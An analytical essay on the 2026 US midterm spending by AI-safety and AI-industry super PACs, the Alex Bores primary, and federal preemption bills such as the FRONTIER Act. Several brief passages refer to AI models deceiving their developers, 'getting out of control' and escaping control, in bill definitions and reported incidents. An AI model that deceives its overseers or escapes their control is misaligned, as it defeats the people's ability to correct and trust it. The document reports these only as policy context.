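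The founders could not have known this in February, when Republicans held both chambers, but the July campaign suits the new Congress better. It opened with more than $7 million in advertising, nearly as much as Defending Our Values reported spending all year, and it focused on politicians who had already supported safeguards. A sitting senator's gratitude may be more useful than a new House member's, and the group can check the senator's record before spending anything.

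### Whether its Republicans wanted AI safeguards

In a reader comment on Transformer's April article about Public First Action's donors, the Substack newsletter One Thousand Means accused the group of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety". By then the network had backed three Republicans for Congress: Ricketts, De La Cruz and Mealer.

The criticism fits Mealer best. Public First Action's website listed preserving state authority over AI as a priority, but Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help write Trump's AI legislative framework into law. Under that framework, which the White House sent to congressional leaders in March, Congress would override state laws that impose "undue burdens". Mealer's public position was closer to Leading the Future's on the question that most divides the two networks.

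Mealer's statement also called for safeguards, and Public First itself accepts preemption if the federal rules are strong enough. On a charitable reading, she wanted a preemption law with strong rules and thought Trump's framework could become one. But the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with the network's demands.

De La Cruz's positions are closer to the network's. On his campaign website, he supported better security at AI labs and stronger export controls on semiconductors. The network's list of policies also includes export controls. Most of the rest of his platform, including investment in energy and support for AI and crypto development, would have suited the industry. Ricketts also has a clear position on chips. However, export controls don't require American AI companies to test their models, so a Republican can support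 the controls and still vote against every domestic safeguard.

Maloy, whom the network backed later, is a good counterexample to the charge. The coverage doesn't describe the positions on AI of four of the eight Republicans, Marques, Singer, Hern and Cowan. Defending Our Values spent $3.4 million supporting these four, nearly half of its spending in favour of candidates. But the coverage also describes no AI record for the Democrats Foushee, Poindexter or Brooks, so a missing description is poor evidence that a candidate has no views on AI.

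Donalds is a more awkward case because both networks evidently considered him an ally. Public First Action praised him as a supporter of guardrails, while Leading the Future was backing his campaign for governor of Florida with $5 million. He may hold positions that both can accept, or he may have told each side what it wanted to hear. Either way, his support is unlikely to determine whether a bill is strong or weak.

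The two sitting House members, Maloy and Hern, raise a further problem because almost every House Republican counted as an opponent of safeguards by the standard Tomorrow Together applied to the 2025 tax bill. A bipartisan network had to decide whether to punish them or try to change their minds.

Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that candidates notice who spends money on their behalf, and that legislators may listen to an interest group or fear angering it because it will probably spend again. If this is right, spending could change candidates' minds, and Public First doesn't need to back ones who already care about AI. Roberts thinks such groups are instead trying to "elect kindred spirits", in which case candidates' thin records are a serious problem.

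Public First could answer much of the criticism by publishing its candidates' replies to the February questionnaire. A written promise to support mandatory testing, for example, would show more commitment than a private conversation, and the group could hold the winners to it. Some candidates might refuse to reply if their answers would be published, but a candidate who will support safeguards only in private is unlikely to vote for them under pressure.

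### Whether it alienated the left

One Thousand Means also accused the group of "polarizing potential allies from the Left" by spending in contentious primaries. For people who want AI safeguards, the value of spending in a primary depends on how likely the money is to change the winner and how differently the two candidates would vote on AI. In a close race between two supporters of regulation, the money is likely to matter to the result, but the candidates would vote similarly on AI, and the losing side may resent the interference.

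Allred's run-off looks like such a race. His opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, had called on Congress to create a regulatory framework for AI. Allred went further by saying that a federal framework should not override state law, a difference that matters to the network. But the network helped to remove a sitting Democrat who might have voted for AI rules.

In North Carolina the network had a stronger reason to expect resentment, because its $1.62 million helped the incumbent, Foushee, survive a challenge from the left. In San Francisco, its gift to Abundant Future helped pay for advertising against Chakrabarti, another candidate of the left. That gift is easier to defend, because Chakrabarti's opponent Wiener had written one of the two most important state AI laws. Supporting Foushee would be as easy to defend only if her challenger was likely to be worse on AI, and the network has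 not publicly argued this.

It is uncertain how much goodwill the network lost over these races. Guardrails Alliance, which progressive organisers lead, joined the network in supporting Bores in June, several months after the North Carolina primary. This suggests that at least some of the left was still willing to work alongside the network. One Thousand Means is a single newsletter, and no survey of left-wing groups shows that they turned against AI safeguards because of Public First's spending.

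The complaint from the left and the complaint about Republicans are also hard to satisfy together. If the network stopped backing conservatives, it would have more reason to spend in Democratic primaries, where it risks offending progressives. If it avoided those primaries as well, only general elections would remain, where voters choose mostly by party and extra advertising has the least effect. A narrower remedy is to stay out of primaries in either party where both candidates support safeguards.

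### How Republicans reacted

Spicer's op-ed urged Republicans to write Trump's AI accord into law, which fits Public First's hope that both parties will claim the issue as their own. But he based his argument on the party's losses, not on the network's advertising.

The network also might not like what he proposes. A Republican effort built on Trump's own policies could include broad preemption of state AI laws, as the March framework did. Both parties would then say they favoured AI safety but disagree about whether states should keep their laws. Public First would have to oppose some of the Republicans it had encouraged, or accept a weaker bill to keep their support.

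Other Republicans were hostile to the people who fund AI safety work, as the anonymous warning about "200 George Soroses" showed. A Republican who accepts the network's help in 2028 may therefore have to explain it to colleagues as well as to a primary opponent like Lyman.

One op-ed and one anonymous remark are too little evidence of what most congressional Republicans think. Their votes in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if Democrats bring a bill on testing or transparency to the floor. We could then compare Maloy, Ricketts, Hern and Cowan with Republicans from similar seats who had no help from the network. If the four vote like the rest of their party, the spending will have done little for AI safeguards, even though all four won.

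## Whether counter-spending protects lawmakers who regulate AI

Carson promised that no politician who backed AI safeguards would stand alone. Most of the network's races did not test that promise, because Leading the Future was not trying to defeat the candidates the network supported. One race that did was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Safety-aligned groups spent more than twice as much to support him, but he lost by four percentage points. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and will enter Congress in January with much the same AI agenda as Bores.

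### The attack on Bores and the response

When Bores, a member of the state assembly, entered the race in October 2025, several of his rivals were better known, according to The Verge (2026). Lasher, also in the assembly, had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Another rival, Jack Schlossberg, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

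Leading the Future began advertising against Bores before the end of 2025. It had spent $1.1 million by 19 February, when Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, was spending its first $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First had launched almost three months earlier, but its network let the industry advertise first. In the meantime, employees of AI companies were giving to Bores's campaign.

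| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent supporting Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| 4 June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | more than $10 million |
| 23 June (primary) | $8.15 million | $19.4 million |

The 4 June figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The 17 June figures come from the Associated Press story *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) and cover only supporters partly funded by Anthropic. The last row comes from *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026).

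More than 70 percent of the money supporting Bores came in the last 19 days. An Emerson College poll showed him level with Lasher on 21 May, when his allies had spent at most $5.5 million. After 4 June his allies outspent Leading the Future by about 3.5 to 1, and he finished four points behind Lasher. The poll could easily have been wrong by that much, so he may not have lost ground, but there is no sign that the extra $14 million helped him.

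Bores's allies also had a smaller advantage than appears in the table. Bloomberg gave $10 million in support of Lasher, according to Fortune. With Leading the Future's spending, that brings the total on the other side to about $18 million, almost as much as the $19.4 million for Bores.

### How the reported totals fit together

Sledge puts the two main networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million. Stan reports that the same networks spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, or roughly $23.1 million in total. The $1.8 million difference matches the gap between the trackers' figures for Jobs and Democracy's June spending. Sledge probably used the lower figure, which would put Jobs and Democracy's spending on Bores at about $13.2 million.

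Nguyen's total of $27.83 million includes the smaller groups. The table's figures for spending for and against Bores account for all but about $280,000 of it, and Guardrails Alliance had pledged $250,000. Wimbish reported in The American Prospect that Guardrails spent its money on two videos about how much AI billionaires wanted to stop Bores.

Two other groups supported Bores on a larger scale. Dream NYC had raised $402,510 by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 of it, and Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street gave $100,000. By 11 June, Dream NYC had spent $1.67 million on Bores, according to an FEC filing (2026), so it must have raised more than $1.2 million in about ten weeks, unless it was spending on credit.

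Chris Larsen, who co-founded the payments company Ripple and has invested in Anthropic, created the other group, You Can Push Back. He pledged $3.5 million, and the group had spent $1.9 million by 4 June. Ripple is one of the largest donors to Fairshake, the crypto industry super PAC whose method the AI investors had copied, and Larsen was now using the same method against them.

### When the help became a line of attack

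Bores's rivals used this support against him. At a debate in early June, Lasher agreed that it was bad for an AI company to spend millions trying to defeat Bores, but said Bores was telling voters "half the story" because Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending money to elect him. Schlossberg argued that the regulation Bores proposed "is a dream come true" for technology companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

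Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its corporate gift in elections, so Lasher's charge was unfair if the nonprofit had kept to that condition. But the nonprofit does not name its other donors, so Bores, the candidate they were helping, could not prove that it had.

Schlossberg also claimed that bots and fake accounts were working for Bores. Nguyen reports that Politico New York then found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in support of Bores, and evidence linking them to You Can Push Back. The group declined to comment. Bores could not control what any of these super PACs did because the law barred him from coordinating with them, and his campaign avoided talking about the ones connected to Anthropic.

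According to Nguyen, Bores had never planned to centre his campaign on AI safety, and the feuding super PACs made him the AI safety candidate. That was not an obvious advantage in Manhattan, where New Yorker reporters found residents just as concerned about affordability, Israel, opposing Donald Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party as about AI. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* summed up Bores's priority as restraining AI companies and Lasher's as restoring confidence in Democrats.

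### What other politicians could conclude

With about 94 percent of ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.04 percent of the vote, Bores 35.01 percent and Schlossberg 10.79 percent, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, put Lasher's lead over Bores at "a few thousand votes". If that means 3,000 to 4,000 votes, between 75,000 and 100,000 people voted, and the AI super PACs spent roughly $300 per voter.

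Bores wrote an AI law, the industry spent $8 million against him, and he lost, which could discourage cautious legislators from regulating AI. Bores had himself warned that the attack would have this effect, Brown and colleagues reported.

Leading the Future's money probably did not decide the race, though. Lasher had strong support from the party establishment. Nadler had endorsed him in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), and so had Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom he once worked as policy director. Fortune reported that observers had expected him to win.

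Leading the Future did not claim the result either. When Axios asked about Bores's loss, co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. Calvin's organisation supports AI regulation, but a comparison with Fairshake, where Vlasto had worked, supports this reading. A group that wants politicians to fear it has good reason to take credit for a defeat, and White recalls that when Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake announced almost at once that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

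Leading the Future also spent nothing against Lasher, although he had co-sponsored the same law and supports a pause on building data centres. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that the industry's message was a threat to anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without its input. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voting for an AI bill is safe but writing one is dangerous. That would still help the industry, because it could discourage legislators from writing AI bills.

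Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attack had backfired. In her account, Americans mostly ignored crypto but are starting to care intensely about AI, so an attack by AI investors draws attention to a candidate many voters will like. She published the piece the day before the vote, so it does not account for Bores's defeat.

There is some good evidence that Leading the Future's involvement backfired, because it gave Bores months of news coverage that he could not have bought. Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist in New York, said Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before then. She also told The Verge that New York is the country's most expensive media market, where a candidate would "kill for any bit of air time".

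But his allies had spent slightly more than his opponents by early June, so their ads could also explain his rise. Many candidates start in single digits and gain as voters learn their names. Piper's claim about voters is only partly right. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had grown in importance more than any other issue, but it ranked 29th out of 39.

Even if the attack did help Bores, that is little reassurance to an established politician. A little-known candidate can gain a lot from becoming famous as the industry's enemy, but a member of Congress whom voters already know, and who expects to win, has more to lose than to gain.

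Leicht thinks both sides wasted their money and frightened politicians away from AI. In July he wrote that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on AI, because super PAC money tends to make a whole race about it. He named no leaders or members. Fear of being caught between the two super PAC networks would especially hurt safety advocates, who need Congress to act, while the industry often benefits when it doesn't.

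Leicht also reports the best defence of the spending, which he heard from political operatives. They thought that if nobody had helped Bores, Leading the Future could have gained a reputation like Fairshake's for ending the careers of people its donors disliked. A 20-point loss might have frightened other lawmakers, even if Lasher had been bound to win anyway, but Bores lost by only four points, and to another supporter of AI regulation.

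This is probably right, and it is the clearest benefit the safety side got for its $19 million. But Bores was already level with Lasher before most of that money arrived, and his allies could probably have prevented a humiliating defeat for much less. They spent the rest trying to win. Kovacevich told Fortune that "they could say they elected a vocal AI regulation champion" if Bores had won.

### How many lawmakers the two sides could afford to fight over

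The New York race was expensive for the industry too. Leading the Future spent about $8 million on it, more than a fifth of the $37.6 million it spent on candidates in the whole cycle. The $76 million its super PACs received would have paid for nine attacks of that size.

But the defence cost more than twice as much as the attack. Public First says it raised more than $100 million, of which $40 million came from Anthropic and could not go to elections. The remaining $60 million would have paid for at most three or four defences on this scale, and tax rules limited how much of it the nonprofit could use this way. A week after the primary, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left combined, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had $31.5 million, according to Axios.

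A second lawmaker in Bores's position that summer would have depended on the nonprofit refilling those accounts quickly. Carson's promise is therefore believable for a few prominent legislators, but much less so for everyone who might vote for an AI bill. The industry can't attack all of them either, but it can choose its targets, and its opponents have to respond to those choices.

The promise would cost less to keep if help arrived earlier. A campaign with money when the first attack appears can define its candidate before the opposition does, and early ads are more effective per dollar than late ones. Public First could set aside a fixed amount for each lawmaker who wrote a major AI law and announce it when that lawmaker enters a race. Other legislators would then know what help to expect.

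The network kept supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. In October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Wiener won in November. But Kovacevich said in June that the New York race was the only one so far in which both camps had fought, which suggests that Wiener had got through his primary without an attack like the one on Bores. His victory shows that a lawmaker can regulate AI and be elected to Congress, but it is little evidence of what protected him.

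### Why the industry spent less after New York

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future spent most of the general election money, mostly in safe seats. Sledge suggested that the New York primary may have forced the industry to avoid publicity.

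Public opinion explains Leading the Future's retreat better than Public First's spending does. Public opinion affected every contested district, and voters were angry about data centres in many places where no safety group had bought an advertisement. If Public First's money had caused the retreat, Leading the Future should have pulled back mainly from races where both groups might spend. It avoided contested races almost everywhere, although Public First had spent in only 14. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million, so a lack of money doesn't explain the retreat either.

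Hashim and Irwin found that the Leading the Future network had spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, one of its late recipients, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending is hard to reconcile with a campaign to punish lawmakers who regulate AI. Perhaps the network wanted an ally in a safe seat and did not mind the bill. Whatever the reason, other members of Congress could see that co-sponsoring an AI safety bill did not automatically make them a target.

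The safety side can take more credit for Leading the Future's trouble with donors. The network's main super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, a founding donor, said Conway regretted giving. Greg Brockman called the matter "so much of a distraction" when he told OpenAI staff that he was dropping his second gift (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

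Hashim and Irwin think the network's founders underestimated both the anger of OpenAI's staff and how much AI safety money would be spent against the network. The attack on Bores may have contributed to that anger, since some staff had given to his campaign. The staff put pressure on Brockman from inside the company, which no super PAC could have done. But Hashim and Irwin argue that the main cause was that Leading the Future committed to opposing regulation shortly before a series of incidents with rogue AI systems made voters want more of it.

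Sam Altman's remark in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working also supports this conclusion. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented it as an admission of defeat. But Altman had reasons to distance OpenAI from the spending, because the company's president had been one of the largest donors and his staff had objected. He was also under pressure on other subjects. In the same Politico interview, he acknowledged that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents of models getting out of control, according to a Russian translation, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (ИноСМИ, 2026).

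The remark is good evidence that one of the industry's most important figures no longer thought the method worked, but not that Public First caused it to fail. A company can conclude that its side's ads are failing because voters dislike the message, regardless of what the other side spends.

### Whether lawmakers became bolder

Many candidates talked more about restraining AI companies. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that candidates in general election races were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". Candidates would not have campaigned this way if they had expected the industry to end their careers.

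Data centres explain much of the change. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Democratic advertising against technology companies ran in 136 races, nearly ten times as many as Public First's independent expenditures covered, so most of these campaigns can't have depended on the network's help. Attacks on data centres would appeal to voters even if no safety group existed.

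El-Sayed's platform is different because it includes a ban on superintelligent AI, which has nothing to do with electricity bills. Safety advocates and the incidents with rogue AI systems may have helped make such a position respectable, but there is no sign that super PAC money was the reason.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, is a better example of a lawmaker who resisted pressure. Earlier in 2026, the White House pushed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He targeted AI super PACs and wealthy technology executives in his state senate campaign, and won his race in June. He told Axios that the chamber might change but "the issues and my focus won't". Axios concluded from that week's results that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic.

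Lasher may be the most instructive case. Safety-aligned groups gave him no help and spent $19 million supporting his opponent. On the night he won, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He supported strict rules both before and after the primary, so he evidently did not need Public First's protection. Its network also spent heavily to defeat a likely ally whose vote it will now have to seek.

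The evidence that lawmakers became quieter is weaker. Leicht's account of nervous congressional leaders dates from July, before much of the public backlash. White argues that the crypto super PACs owed much of their leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which the November results have greatly reduced. The same may be true of Leading the Future, which copied their method. But this effect is hard to measure, because legislators who decide not to write an AI bill leave no public record of that decision, while those who defy the industry talk to reporters. Confidential interviews with state legislators and their staff would be a better way to find out how many bills legislators decided not to introduce after seeing what happened to Bores.

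## Whether to trade state AI laws for federal safety rules

In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, published a draft of an ambitious AI safety bill, the Great American AI Act. She had written it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The bill would have created federal safety rules for the most powerful models and, in return, stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Advocates of AI safeguards ran advertisements against Trahan, but people who want safeguards disagree about whether the politicians they help elect should vote for a bargain like this.

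### What the draft would have required

Trahan and Obernolte released the 269-page text on 4 June, with support from two more members of each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was a discussion draft, meant to attract comments before they introduced a bill. Its safety rules covered "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists what a developer of such models with more than $500 million in revenue would have to do:

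- publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new model's risks by the time of its release
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury
- hire a licensed outside auditor to check whether the company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough

Breaking the rules could cost a company $1 million a day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that an AI model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

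The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models, a permanent basis in law and the job of licensing the auditors. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times the $15 million it was receiving, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

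Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on catastrophic risks from AI, thought this draft was the best federal framework anyone had yet introduced. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that states can't run a complicated regulatory programme as well as the federal government can. Under California's SB 53, for example, a company can comply by publishing a vague safety plan, and he considers the one from Elon Musk's xAI "barebones". The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these plans. Licensing auditors would also have made it harder for them to win business by being lenient.

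The federal rules were stronger in only some respects. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, and that the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. Bullock found a bigger gap. The draft didn't clearly require a company to do anything if an auditor decided that its precautions were inadequate.

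### Which state laws it would have overridden

The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and could still apply general laws, such as those on civil rights and product liability. Trahan's office said that federal versions would replace three state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal versions. California would also lose a law requiring summaries of training data and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content.

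Bullock expected courts to strike down more than that, because companies can obey many laws about deployment only by changing how they train their models. The Supreme Court had stopped California from regulating slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. By the same reasoning, a state probably couldn't regulate training by banning the release of models trained in a certain way. He thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override laws that protect children from chatbots.

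He was more worried about losing future state laws. AI will probably become more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, and the draft would have stopped states from responding with new rules on development. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. But he would have accepted a swap in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would at least have stayed neutral on such a swap.

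### The advertisements against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that attacked Trahan, is legally separate from the Public First network, but Brad Carson is president of ARI and co-founded Public First. MASSterList's *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes ARI's two ads, which had a six-figure budget. In the first, ARI showed 1960s civil rights demonstrations, warned that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and told viewers that Trahan was "taking their side". In the second, it played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots linked to a suicide and a school shooting, then asked viewers to call Trahan.

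The first ad was misleading, since the draft kept general civil rights laws. ARI had a serious argument that victims of a biased algorithm often need the developer's records to prove discrimination, but that doesn't show that Trahan had sided with people who want to abolish civil rights. The second ad had more basis, because the draft might have overridden some laws on chatbots and children.

ARI began campaigning against the trade before the public could see what Trahan had obtained in return. It announced its ads on a Monday in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* (MacKenzie), three days before the draft came out. *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI's statement on the draft's release, said the ads had launched that week.

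Trahan told the columnist Jon Keller that her draft took the toughest state laws and made them national. She had invited states to help enforce them because "everyone is a little fearful of under enforcement in a Trump administration". Keller noted that she faced only token opposition for re-election, so the ads could do little except alienate an ally or warn others against working with Republicans.

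### Why the coalition refused

According to Leicht, the coalition refused the trade because it decided to wait for better terms and because it relies on a broad alliance. The labour unions and child safety groups in that alliance would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk.

The allies' objections are easy to confirm. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) is mostly about those three groups of harms and discusses catastrophic risk last. The ACLU objected that the draft could block state laws on privacy and discrimination. In September the Democrat Perriello compared preemption to NAFTA, the trade agreement that many American workers blame for factory closures, in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026).

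Opposition also came from both parties. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress in a letter to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. ARI helped to organise the letter, according to the Office of Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). State legislators have an interest in keeping their own powers, but the near-even party split suggests that the objection wasn't limited to progressives.

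ARI's further reason was that the draft had "no substantive requirements for model safety". This overstates the case, because auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate. But as Bullock noticed, the company might have been free to ignore the auditors, and in that case states could not have imposed stricter rules on development.

### Whether the campaign deterred compromise

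Leicht admits he liked the draft and complains that ARI's ads didn't mention the draft's safety gains. He doubts it would have passed anyway, and worries more that other politicians open to such trades will now expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

The ads were also in tension with Carson's promise to stand by politicians who back AI safeguards. A safety group was now attacking Trahan for drafting an AI law, just as the industry had attacked Alex Bores for writing one. Carson could reply that Trahan's draft removed safeguards as well as adding them, but a cautious legislator may notice only that both politicians were attacked.

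ARI took a more flexible position in its later publications than in its ads, which partly answers Leicht's criticism. Carson wrote in the Boston Globe that Trahan was right to seek federal standards, and conceded that her draft left many state laws in place. ARI said it often celebrates incremental progress and would not oppose a federal framework just for being modest. The ads included none of this, so Leicht's criticism of them stands.

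There is little sign that the campaign frightened the people closest to the draft. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) shows that Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the same four colleagues on 23 July. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only those six sponsors in September. Other members may have stayed away because of the ads, or because few bills attract much support just before an election.

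### What seven weeks of bargaining changed

The revised bill is an early test of the coalition's bet that terms would improve. The table draws on the two official summaries, the second being the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate AI model development | Only rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
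| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Courts could order companies to obey the rules | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models that deceive their developers | Not a reportable incident | Reportable if the deception shows a much higher catastrophic risk |
| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary, with no budget specified |
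| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report violations of federal AI law | No protection |

Preemption became much narrower, close to the trade that Bullock had called reasonable. The government also gained the power to stop a model, which none of the state laws being traded provided. But the bill no longer included funding for CAISI, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the new office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". The post also pointed out that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Some dangerous models may therefore escape the rules as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

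The ads deserve little credit for these changes. Bullock, the state legislators and many civil society groups had all asked for narrower preemption, and Trahan had published the draft to get this kind of feedback.

The July bill divided safety advocates. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal bill on frontier AI to date, in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge called it "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the improvements but objected that preemption would be permanent and would begin at once, while the auditing system would take years to build. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives large developers a year to publish their safety plans, so if Carson is right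 about when preemption starts, there could be a year in which neither state nor federal law requires a plan.

Carson also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits outweighed its dangers. A company that expected its model to add hundreds of billions of dollars to the economy could accept a considerable chance of a billion-dollar disaster. An auditor might disagree, but by then the model could already be in use.

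### Where Public First and Leading the Future part

Public First Action will accept preemption only in return for stronger safeguards. Its published agenda is short, but ARI has spelled out what a strong law would contain. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets these minimum conditions:

- Developers don't set the safety standards alone.
- The standards are mandatory, and the government has the final say over them.
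- Models pass a substantive evaluation before release.
- A clear procedure exists for restricting or pausing a dangerous model.
- Independent experts check compliance, and the government does this work until a private market is ready.
- Preemption covers only the subjects that the federal law regulates, and only if the law meets the other conditions.

Leading the Future campaigned for preemption, treating a uniform national policy as a goal in itself, and supported the weakened RAISE Act. It would therefore probably split with Public First over a federal law that copied today's state laws and barred states from going further. Leading the Future could accept that law because it would set uniform national rules with fairly light duties. Public First would have to reject it, because companies would face no stronger safeguards than before and states could no longer add them.

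They also differ over how much state law to override. ARI would leave states free to regulate everything except a few national security risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. That would do little for a company that wants to avoid fifty sets of rules, because most state AI bills concern other subjects, such as children, employment and privacy.

### What the election did to the bargain

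In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, they would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan framework with one of their own that conceded less to the industry on preemption. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Trahan is trying to keep her bill central to the debate by strengthening it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says that the transparency rules in the July bill once seemed the most that a Republican Congress would pass, but are now "table stakes".

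Her updated version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require reports of near misses. The government could order a company to fix specific problems, or pause a model if the company had not adequately controlled catastrophic risks. Under the July bill, the government would have had to wait until a catastrophe was imminent. The new terms go a long way towards meeting ARI's conditions, so the coalition was right that better terms would come. But they are still proposals, and the election and a series of AI incidents probably did more to improve them than the coalition's refusal did.

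Since the election, Democrats no longer need to offer preemption to get a bill through the House. They will still need a few Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Preemption is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return, as his administration has repeatedly tried to override state laws.

States are also strengthening the AI laws they would give up in a trade. Trahan reports that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national one, which strengthens the case for waiting.

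Waiting is risky, though, because the White House is already regulating frontier AI without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thinks some of the draft's critics underestimate this risk. Without legislation, officials will keep making such decisions case by case, with little protection for companies and no guarantee that officials will act when a model is dangerous.

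Safety advocates now agree closely enough that they could ask their allies in Congress to support preemption only on subjects that the federal law covers, and only once the matching federal rules are in force. That would close the gap Carson identified and still give companies a single set of rules on catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener's response would be a good test of whether the offer is strong enough, because supporting it would mean voting to override his own law, SB 53.
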